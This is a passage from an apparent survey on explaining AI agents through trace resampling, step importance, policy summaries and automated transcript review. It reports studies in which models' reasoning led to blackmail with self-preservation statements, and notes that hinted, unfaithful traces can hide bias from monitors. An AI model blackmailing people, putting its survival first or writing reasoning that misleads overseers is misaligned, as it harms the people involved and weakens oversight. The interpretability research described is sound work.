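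The origin of the sentences may not explain the whole difference. One handwritten sentence reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", answers a specific idea about getting a passcode. A specific objection may be more persuasive. Macar and colleagues also had an agent compose insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, and these too had less effect than resampling. A sentence apparently has to fit the current line of thought, not just consist of likely words.

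Off-policy edits, such as handwritten sentences, can have strong effects. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 55.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot policy that writes a reasoning chain before it moves. When the researchers swapped objects in the instruction but replaced the policy's reasoning with a correct chain, it regained 47.8 percentage points of its lost success rate. Making the same swap in the reasoning, with a correct instruction, lowered its success rate by 20.8 points.

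### Thoughts that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence does not stop the model from writing it again. Macar and colleagues call the persistence of an idea its *resilience*, and measure it as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is close enough, cut the trace there and let the model continue again.
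4. Stop when no new sentence is close enough. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived.

They then compare two measures of a sentence's importance. Both use D, the Kullback–Leibler distance from SARFA's formula:

importance = D(outcomes when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

importance++ = D(outcomes when its meaning appears nowhere in the rest of the trace ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

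For the first measure, a continuation counts even if the model repeats the idea two lines later. The second leaves such continuations out.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to four models. For each model, they used 20 traces that ended in blackmail, with 100 continuations per sentence. All types of sentence looked about equally important by the first measure, but the second singled out sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to tell the executive that his affair would come out.

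Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any type. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Inserting more such statements also made little difference.

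Macar and colleagues conclude that statements such as "I must survive" work more as justifications than as causes. The statements probably did not drive the blackmail, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the motive. Deleting them leaves the emails about the erasure in the model's input, and a model could act on that threat without writing that it wants to survive. Removing the threat from the emails would test the motive more directly. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and warn that it does not settle whether current models try to preserve themselves.

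The second measure also has a statistical weakness. It selects continuations by what the model wrote after the cut, and those in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways, such as being shorter or following a different plan from the start. These differences may account for part of the measured effect.

### Moving a trace to a question without the hint

Zaman and Srivastava found that a trace written with a hint still favours the hinted answer when the prompt no longer contains the hint. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where in the trace this influence enters. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions, 100 times each with and without a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the suggestion made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question,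 they chose one trace that gave the wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

Macar and colleagues then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The model continued the trace without having seen the hint, yet it did not immediately reject the reasoning. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

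A gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any trace that ends in a certain answer will probably make that answer more likely as more of the trace is included, with or without a hint. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. The missing "Waits" are stronger evidence, because von Recum and colleagues found that doubt helps models recover. If hints suppress doubt, they may also prevent the model from correcting their effect.

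This means that someone monitoring a model may not find a clear lie in an unfaithful trace, because each step may be reasonable even though the selection of steps is biased.

### From Atari interventions to trace edits

Atrey and colleagues sorted changes to an Atari game by whether they altered the pixels, the game's state and the concept under test. Edits to a trace have rough counterparts:

| Atari intervention | Nearest edit to a trace | Where the comparison fails |
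|---|---|---|
| Distortion: change the pixels but not the game | Paraphrase a sentence or add random characters | Wording can affect the next step, as when a paraphrase removes "wait" |
| Semantics-preserving: change the game but keep the concept | Raise the fare and the limit in a sentence by $50 each, so that the comparison comes out the same | The customer's message and the search results still give the old amounts |
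| Fat-hand: change the concept and something else by accident | Insert a handwritten doubt that also interrupts the argument | The model may react to the interruption and not to the doubt |

The comparison fails mainly because an Atari game redraws its bricks from a separate underlying state, while a trace has no such state from which someone could reconstruct the sentence about the customer's limit.

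On-policy resampling is the closest equivalent to changing a game's state and letting the game draw the new screen, because the model writes the new text itself. The resulting trace is therefore one that could really occur, but the researcher gives up some control over what it contains. If the model never writes a sentence expressing doubt about its plan in hundreds of attempts, the researcher can't test the effect of such a sentence on-policy.

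If a researcher deletes a thought from a reasoning trace, the language model can write it again in its next sentence. Atari games also have no counterpart to this resilience, because the agent cannot put back bricks that a researcher moves in Breakout.

### Changing what a tool returns

Agents that use tools do have a state outside their text. For the rebooking agent, that state includes the airline's database, so changing a fare there before a run is the closest equivalent to moving the bricks.

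Changing a search result after the agent has written that a flight costs $60 more leaves the trace in conflict with its input. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) avoids this conflict when testing models that call a tool to look at part of a picture. The researchers keep everything up to and including the call, then replace the returned image with a random section of the picture. They measure the model's preference among the possible answers before the call, after the real image and after the random one. This isolates the immediate effect of the image, but it doesn't show how the model would have continued or whether it would have asked for another view.

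Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, changed both the state and the reasoning. Their agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had switched but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning before each command, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rules, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. Neither dots of the same length nor an accurate table of the locks gave this benefit.

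In one experiment, an earlier note in the agent's replies correctly described a file as unlocked, and a new message then announced that its lock had switched. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 with it. In a rerun, numbering the announcements in the order they occurred reduced the reasoning agent's errors from 26 to 13.

The researchers also gave agents reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value. The agents tended to act on that reasoning even though their own history contradicted it. This is a large effect for text from another context, and the opposite of the repairs that von Recum and colleagues observed. The agents likely followed the reasoning because they received it finished and went straight on to the command, with little opportunity to correct it. Whether an edit changes an action thus depends partly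 on how much the model can still write before it acts.

### A test on the rebooking agent

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether the rebooking agent proposes the 20:45 flight because it compared the fares with the customer's $100 limit. She has the price-checking agent and the list-order agent, which always takes the last search result, but does not know which is which. Both wrote the same trace. (The numbers below are invented.)

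She first replaces the original comparison with a handwritten error, "The 20:45 costs $160 more, so it is over her limit", and lets each agent continue. The price-checking agent looks at the search results again, corrects the figure to $60 and proposes the 20:45. The list-order agent also proposes the 20:45, because it never used the fare. Project Ariadne's rule would count both traces as unfaithful, although the price-checking agent relied on the comparison enough to correct it.

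Next she cuts each trace before the comparison and samples continuations until she has 200 in which the next sentence is about something else. With the original sentence in place, the price-checking agent proposed the 20:45 in 95% of runs. The new continuations give this result:

| Price-checking agent's continuation | Runs | Proposed the 20:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the fares with the limit later | 150 | 135 (90%) |
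| Never compares them | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Over all 200 runs, the rate falls from 95% to 80%, which gives an importance of 0.14. In the 50 runs where the agent never makes the comparison again, the rate falls to 50%, which gives an importance++ of 0.83. Importance understates the effect because the agent usually makes the comparison again. Importance++ may overstate it, since an agent that never mentions the limit may have been thinking about departure times instead. For the list-order agent, the rate stays at 95% in both groups, so both measures are zero.

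That result alone does not prove that the list-order agent ignores the price, because it might compare the fares without writing anything, like the model that silently corrected the hypotenuse. The developer also changes the database before a new run, so that the 20:45 actually costs $160 more. The price-checking agent now tells the customer that neither flight is within her limit. The list-order agent still proposes the 20:45 and writes a new reason for it.

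Changing the fare shows which agent responds to price, and resampling shows whether the written comparison contributes to that response. Together they support the explanation much better than either does alone. But the developer needed at least 200 continuations to test one sentence. To follow each run to the booking, she would also have to reset the database and the simulated customer every time. Macar and colleagues identify the computation required as the main limitation of resampling, and in a run of 60 turns a developer would have to choose a few steps to test.

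## Importance: which states and which reasoning steps matter

Researchers who studied game agents also had to choose what to examine, because nobody can watch every game an agent plays. They looked for the moments when the choice of action mattered most.

### Important states in games

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick scenes for a summary of an agent's play by scoring each state. The score is the gap between the best and the worst action value:

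I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For a self-driving car, a turn in a city scores low if every route takes about the same time. A highway exit scores high, because missing it causes a long delay.

The robot's game has two states to compare. At the fork, going right has an action value of 3 and going left has 2, so I = 1. At the bridge, crossing has a value of 4 and turning back has 0, so I = 4. A summary with room for one clip would show the bridge.

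Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the plain average of the action values, rather than the lowest one, from the highest, and call a state critical if the result exceeds a threshold. The fork gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the bridge gets 4 − 2 = 2, so with a threshold of 1 only the bridge is critical. They also tried calling a state critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions. That works only if the agent acts fairly randomly when little is at stake. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that if an agent always makes the same choice in a given state, every state would count as critical.

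A single terrible option can distort the first formula. If the robot could also jump off a cliff at the fork and lose 20 points, the fork would score 23, higher than the bridge, even if the robot never jumped. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, so the fork would still score 1.

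Other weaknesses come from the action values. Doubling every reward doubles the gaps between action values without changing which actions are best, so a score of 4 for one agent may mean less than a score of 2 for another. The values are also the agent's own estimates, and a badly trained agent may give every action a similar value in a dangerous situation. Huang and colleagues use such omissions to show people when an agent needs supervision. If a car's list of critical states leaves out pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, a passenger learns to be ready to take over in that situation.

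The states where the choice of action matters most don't necessarily show the agent's strategy, either. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the formula to a small version of Pac-Man, and the top-ranked states had Pac-Man right next to the food. Moving away would be a bad mistake there, but a player would hardly need guidance to avoid it.

### The advantage of a reasoning step

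The formula is of little use for text. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each point, and at least one of them would usually do harm. If the action is a whole sentence, there are too many options to list. Group-based training doesn't supply the action values either, since it only compares finished runs. But researchers can estimate the advantage of the step the model wrote.

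Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do this by giving a run a reward of 1 if it ends in the same final answer as the original trace and 0 otherwise. They then proceed as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the step and let the model continue 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original answer estimates V.
2. Cut the trace just after the step and do the same. This share estimates Q.
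3. Subtract: A = Q − V.

If 47 of 50 continuations reach the answer with the step and 26 of 50 without it, the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = +0.42. A researcher who cares about accuracy can instead reward correct answers.

The main example is a competition geometry problem. At one point the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again, which did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences express doubt, and a reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

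With fifty continuations, a single comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more, and a trace with hundreds of steps will show many large differences by chance. Du and colleagues therefore treat the probability as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps, and pool the continuations within each stretch. They call a step *consequential* if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 percentage points and they can place it at that exact step. When they divided the continuations into halves, 97–99% of the consequential steps they found in one half also appeared in the other, compared with 10–36% when each step was tested separately.

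The method is less suited to gradual change. In simulations, it often attributed a climb spread over five or ten steps to just one of them. It could also miss an influence like the professor's hint that Macar and colleagues studied, which usually built up over many sentences.

Most experiments used mathematics problems and small Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the smallest model with its thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%, or one or two steps in a trace of 300. Hard competition problems nearly always produced at least one consequential step, while easy problems often produced none.

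### Four meanings of "important"

Someone who calls a step important may have any of these comparisons in mind:

| Meaning | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Stakes of a state | The best and worst actions available |
| Advantage of a step | The expected outcome after the step and the expected outcome just before it |
| Logical necessity | The outcome with the step's content and the outcome without it |
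| Shift in answers | The whole spread of final answers with the step and with a different one |

When an agent is reliable, the right action has only a small advantage, even where the stakes are high. Just before the rebooking agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the stakes are as high as they can be, because a wrong date would reduce the reward from 1 to 0. But if the agent enters the right date in 99% of runs, doing so has an advantage of only 0.01.

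A step can even be necessary and have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. In "(A or B) and C", where A is false and B and C are true, the model has to work out that "A or B" is true. If it wrote "false", it would probably get the whole expression wrong. But if it always gets this step right, its probability of reaching the correct answer is 1 both before the step (V) and after it (Q), so the advantage is 0.

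They also derive how advantage relates to a direct comparison with the alternatives. If the model takes a step with probability p, then

Q(step) − average Q(all other steps) = A / (1 − p)

The rebooking agent proposes the 20:45 flight in 95% of runs if its reasoning settles on that flight and in 20% otherwise, so the difference is always 0.75. The advantage depends on how often its reasoning settles on that flight:

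| Share of traces that settle on the 20:45 | V | Advantage | Difference from the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.9425 | 0.0075 | 0.75 |

At 100% the formula would divide zero by zero, because no alternatives remain to compare. Advantage therefore measures how much a step changed the run's likely outcome. This makes it useful for finding turning points but poorly suited to deciding which steps can be safely deleted. Du and colleagues did not test the direct comparison, because it requires first deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

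### Thought Anchors and the spread of answers

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) decided whether a replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original by using a program that scores how similar two sentences are. Their measure is the distance D between the answers the model gives after the original sentence and those it gives after a replacement with a different meaning. Macar and colleagues later reused this measure in a study of blackmail.

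The study used a 14-billion-parameter model and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, it took one correct and one incorrect trace and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the answer most, while calculations had less influence. Using a different measure, Du and colleagues also found that expressions of uncertainty were often consequential in correct solutions, which gives the result some support.

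In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with five digits of four bits each, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test, they missed the importance of this sentence, because the model had chosen a good method but had not yet done the calculation.

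Du and colleagues object that D ignores direction and can be large for irrelevant reasons. An invented case with three possible answers shows the problem:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Advantage | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the step | 50% | 40% | 10% | | |
| With step X | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.42 |
| With step Y | 80% | 16% | 4% | +0.30 | 0.22 |

The advantage here is calculated for correctness. D ranks X above Y, although X only replaces one wrong answer with another. Someone who wants to know how the model made a particular mistake might still care about X, so D is useful for exploring a trace before deciding which answer matters. D is unnecessary for a yes-or-no decision. When Macar and colleagues studied a model that screened job applicants, they measured the change in the probability of an interview.

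### Reading importance from the text

Estimating advantage takes thousands of continuations, so it would be convenient if a reader could pick out the important steps without them. Du and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could do this, using four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage.

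They scored the judges by average precision, which is high when the consequential steps come near the top of a judge's ranking. Random guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels contain sampling error. They therefore used half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half, which gave an estimated *noise ceiling* of about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main problems and 0.080 on a separate set.

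Training models specifically for this task helped, but mostly for traces that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Correct final answer | Incorrect final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of trained models | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Consequential steps among the 0.5% ranked highest | 8–16% | 55–60% |

A shortcut may partly explain the better results for incorrect answers. In those traces, the line that states the final answer is often consequential, apparently because the model made up an answer at the end, and a trained model can learn to flag that line. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that solved a problem.

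Much stronger judges exist, and untrained judges improved with size, so 0.08 is unlikely to be the limit. But larger trained judges did little better than smaller ones, which suggests that part of the missing information is not in the text. Advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written. The same correction has a large advantage if the model would usually have missed the error, and none if it would have found the error two lines later.

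People do poorly on a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people traces for simple arithmetic problems and asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were removed. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one question, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The test measures effects on a later sentence, not on the final answer, and deleting a sentence can disrupt the text without changing the solution. Still, the result suggests that people look for logical connections between sentences when the actual influence may come from something else.

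### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In their one experiment outside mathematics, Du and colleagues also used their measure to study the effect of a hint. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with thinking mode on, 100 stories from people asking whether they had behaved badly. For every story, online readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the share of cases in which the model judged the author not in the wrong rose from 37% to 95%.

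In one trace, the model debated the story at length and then cited the expert's opinion. A hint test would count this as an acknowledgement, but the probability of the answer had been close to 1 from the start, so even that sentence barely raised it. The reasoning may still have played a part, because every continuation may have reached the answer by writing something that deferred to the expert. As with the logical expression, advantage cannot distinguish an answer that is already fixed from one that the model will reliably work out.

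Asking for the answer early can help distinguish them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: making the model answer at once, training a *probe* (a small classifier) on the model's internal activity, and having another language model read the text so far.

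On MMLU, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probes and forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes, forced answers and reader improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two tests differed much less.

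Some questions did benefit from the later reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens but kept 97% of the original accuracy. The researchers also report that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's confidence shifts, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU show a weaker contrast. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the others. These steps also didn't reliably come just before or after a shift in confidence, so a "wait" is weak evidence that the model was undecided.

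This and the earlier results give a practical way to interpret a step with no advantage. If the model can already give its final answer without further reasoning, the step probably came after the answer was settled. If it cannot, but its continuations nearly always reach that answer, the step may be part of a necessary calculation that the model performs reliably.

### Measuring importance when the agent acts

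The definition of advantage carries over unchanged from game agents to language models, but estimating it takes much more computation. Sampling 50 continuations at each step of a 300-step trace produces 15,000 continuations. Each covers half the trace on average, so together they contain about as much text as 7,500 complete traces. Du and colleagues left out the longest thinking traces for this reason, and Boppana and colleagues consider resampling too computationally demanding for models as large as theirs.

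Scoring whole turns reduces the number of places to cut the run, but each continuation has to run to the end of the task. Explaining just one of the 64-turn software-engineering runs that Zhang describes would take roughly 210 million tokens at 50 continuations per turn.

A developer can reset a test database and a simulated customer before each continuation, but cannot undo an email the agent has sent or ask a real customer to answer the same proposal 50 times. The measured advantage therefore describes the agent in the simulation, and may be wrong if real customers respond differently.

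The developer also has to cut the run in the right place. Suppose the customer accepts the 20:45 flight 70% of the time, and the run succeeds 95% of the time after a "yes" and 25% of the time after a "no". Just after the proposal, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 74%. If the developer cuts the run after a "yes" instead, she measures 95% and credits the agent with 21 percentage points that came from the customer's reply.

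Macar and colleagues used a design that needed less compute for the model that screened applicants. For each version of an application, they collected 500 traces, generated only one continuation from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. Descriptions of the applicant as overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection. The averages show which kinds of reasoning usually matter, but not which sentence decided a particular case.

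To investigate one failed booking, a developer could start at the call to `update_reservation_flights`, where the stakes are highest. If the chance of success is already low just before that call, she can test the midpoint of the preceding turns, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. In a run of 64 turns, this means testing about six points, with about 300 continuations in total, if the chance of success fell only once.

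## Summaries of behaviour: from selected game clips to automated reading of transcripts

A policy summary describes how an agent acts in general, so that people can choose between agents or decide how much to let one do unsupervised. It would cover how the rebooking agent treats its other customers, which finding the decisive turn in one failed booking does not show. Amir and Amir point out that people who instead watched an agent for a few hours would find most of what they saw uninteresting, such as a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and might give up before anything important happened. They compare a summary to the highlights video that a sports scouting agency makes of a player, except that a summary should show failures too.

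### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm ranks states by importance, the gap between the best and worst action values, and builds a short clip around each of the top ones. In Amir and Amir's experiments with a version of Pac-Man, a summary had five clips of 40 states each. The algorithm makes its choices while the agent plays:

1. Keep the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
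2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, give the new state a place. If it is full, compare the new state with the least important one in the summary, and replace that one if the new state is more important.
4. Let the agent play for ten more states, then save the latest 40 as the clip. The viewer sees what led up to the important state and what happened just after it.
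5. Consider no other state for the summary until 50 have gone by, so that clips do not overlap.
6. Stop after 50 games.

Similar moments can fill all five places, for example if Pac-Man is often next to a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore changes the comparison in step 3. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one and replaces that state if the new one is more important.

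Suppose a summary of the robot's game has room for two clips. It already contains the fork, with an importance of 1, and a bridge crossing in calm weather, with an importance of 4. The robot then crosses in a strong wind, a state with an importance of 5. HIGHLIGHTS drops the fork and keeps both crossings, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV drops the calm crossing and keeps the fork.

When Amir and Amir asked people which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them, people chose the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first clips of play. The first clips were especially misleading because the best agent seemed to take risks early. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further when the two agents were close in skill. Its summary of the weaker agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man.

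Neither algorithm shows how often a situation arises. Amir and Amir acknowledge that viewers may give a single event too much weight, and they want summaries to convey how likely each state is.

### Choosing examples for a particular reader

HIGHLIGHTS makes no assumption about what viewers will infer from the clips. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, start from the reader instead. They look for the set T of k examples from which a reader could best reconstruct the whole policy:

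choose T to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*)

Here π\* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the reader generalises, π̂ is the policy such a reader would infer from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Lage and colleagues compare two models of the reader. An imitating reader expects the agent to repeat what it did in similar states. A goal-inferring reader infers the agent's goal and predicts what it would do to reach it. Suppose both readers see the robot go right at the fork, and the chest is then moved to the left-hand path. The imitating reader might still predict right, while the goal-inferring reader would predict left.

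In three simulated tasks, Lage and colleagues made summaries for two kinds of simulated reader and tested each summary on both. With few exceptions, readers did best with the summaries made for them. The table gives the share of unseen actions that the simulated readers predicted correctly from the summaries later shown to people. Lage and colleagues picked these summaries partly because they showed the pattern clearly. In the HIV task, the agent uses six measurements to decide whether to give one of two drugs, both or neither. In the grid task, it moves across coloured tiles that carry different rewards.

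| Task | Summary made for | Imitating reader | Goal-inferring reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitating reader | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Goal-inferring reader | 76% | 91% |
| Grid | Imitating reader | 63% | 20% |
| Grid | Goal-inferring reader | 24% | 91% |

The results with 147 people were less clear. In the HIV task, 78% said they had looked for similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. Summaries designed for readers who imitate also worked better in that task: people predicted 45% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 33% for the other summaries and 25% for guessing. In the grid task, the type of summary made no difference (38% and 37%), but how people reasoned did. The 20 who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and the 11 who described looking for similar cases got 27%.

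The match between the assumed and the real reader mattered in only one of the two tasks that people tried, but in that task the summaries also differed in layout, with one kind showing separate states and the other showing short sequences. The simulations are stronger evidence. They show that a summary can be accurate in every example and still lead a reader to infer the wrong policy.

### Showing where two agents disagree

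People who want to compare two agents could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that this often fails for two good agents, because both may consider the same states important and act identically in them. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which the agents would act differently:

1. Let one agent play, and ask the other in each state what it would do.
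2. When their choices differ, let the second agent take over for a few steps and record where it ends up.
3. Return to the state where they disagreed, and let the first agent continue.
4. Repeat the process with the roles reversed.
5. Show the most important disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once.

Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by how far apart the agents' last states are in value:

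importance = |V(last state of the first agent) − V(last state of the second agent)|

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates, after rescaling each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. If they rate one last state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. But the score can miss disagreements in which each agent prefers its own last state. If each rates its own at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.2 and the importance is zero. A fast driver and a cautious driver could often disagree in this way, and a buyer choosing between them would want to know.

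In a test with 74 people and three Frogger agents, DISAGREEMENTS helped people identify the better player in all three comparisons. Some people who watched HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. A second test, with 45 people and simulated highway driving, gave mixed results. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the five clips in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car all happened to come from the bottom lane.

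Summaries of the most important moments would look alike for the price-checking and list-order agents, since both call `update_reservation_flights` after the customer agrees. A search for disagreements would instead give both agents the same requests and keep those where they propose different flights, such as a request where the cheaper flight comes first in the list. The developer would have to compare the proposed flights rather than the wording, and sample each agent several times.

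### When a language model writes the summary

People who watch clips have to find the patterns in an agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find them instead. A game agent plays 50 games, and a set of rules turns everything it observes and does into plain sentences. GPT-4-turbo then reads the whole log and writes ten descriptions of the agent's habits, strengths and weaknesses. A program picks one that is neither the closest to the average of the ten nor the furthest from it, because the closest tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

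Admoni and colleagues tried the method on seven agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors, lava and moving obstacles. For six of the agents, graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own descriptions. The model's summaries contained 81.4% of the points the students had made, and the students accepted 81.9% of the model's points, with half credit for partial matches. They all rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

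In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. Participants also watched a 20-second video of each of three agents and had to identify which one a summary described. People who read the written summaries were not significantly more accurate for any agent, though they were more confident for one.

The participants' comments suggest that they liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behaviour. One noticed that the agent turned at odd moments in the video and wrote that the summary "explains why". But GPT-4-turbo had only a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, with no access to its network, so any reason it gave was an inference from behaviour, as a viewer's would be.

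The example that Admoni and colleagues print in full shows how such an inference can go wrong. It describes an agent that could see everything in front of it, which they had trained alongside a short-sighted one. According to the summary, the agent has "a limited perception range" and might do better with a wider field of vision. The prompt had asked the model to work out what the agent could see, and the model got it wrong in the same fluent style as the rest. The summary also refers to 70 games, although the log had 50. (Seventy was the maximum number of steps in a game.)

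A written summary can draw on far more play than anyone would watch, state how often something happens, and make claims that readers can test one by one. However, those claims can be false. A clip shows something that really happened, although it may be unrepresentative. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges that as summaries become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to tell whether they are faithful. As one remedy, Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern the model describes, so that readers can check it.

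### Reading thousands of transcripts

Language-model agents need no rules to turn their behaviour into sentences, because their transcripts are mostly text already. The difficulty is the amount. A single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, and a developer may have thousands of them. Transluce, an AI research lab, built Docent to have language models do most of the reading. The work usually goes as follows:

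1. *Choose the runs.* The developer takes all of them, a random sample or a group such as the failed runs.
2. *Ask a question.* It can be open, such as why the agent fails, or a *rubric*, a written rule for deciding whether a transcript shows a certain behaviour.
3. *Have an LLM judge read each transcript separately.* In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the judge checks whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and if so, which files and why.
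4. *Group the answers.* Another model call sorts the file errors by cause.
5. *Check the evidence.* The judge can cite passages, which Docent turns into links to the transcript, as Transluce's *Search and clustering* describes.

Inspect Scout, a similar tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can run "scanners" over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI lists ready-made scanners that look for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

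Writing the rubric is hard. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Docent, the speaker notes that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy. Docent therefore helps users turn a vague description into a detailed decision procedure. For the rebooking agent, different judges would give different answers to "Was the agent careless?" With a better rubric, the judge would find each call to `update_reservation_flights`, look for an earlier message in which the customer accepts that flight, and flag the run if there is none. This would catch a fault that the agent's reward misses.

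### Flags from 83 runs

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, used Docent to look for behaviour that goes with failure. They had an agent built on o4-mini attempt the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, and one built on GPT-4.1 attempt 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which involve finding information on the web. A GPT-5 judge read each transcript without being told whether the run had succeeded. It checked for six kinds of fault, and Chaduvula and colleagues compared how often it flagged each one in failed and in successful runs:

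ratio = P(flag | failure) / P(flag | success)

These are the results for the airline tasks:

| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% | 2.7 |
| Did not keep to its plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 1.6 |
| Acted against the goal or requirements | 63.2% | 41.9% | 1.5 |
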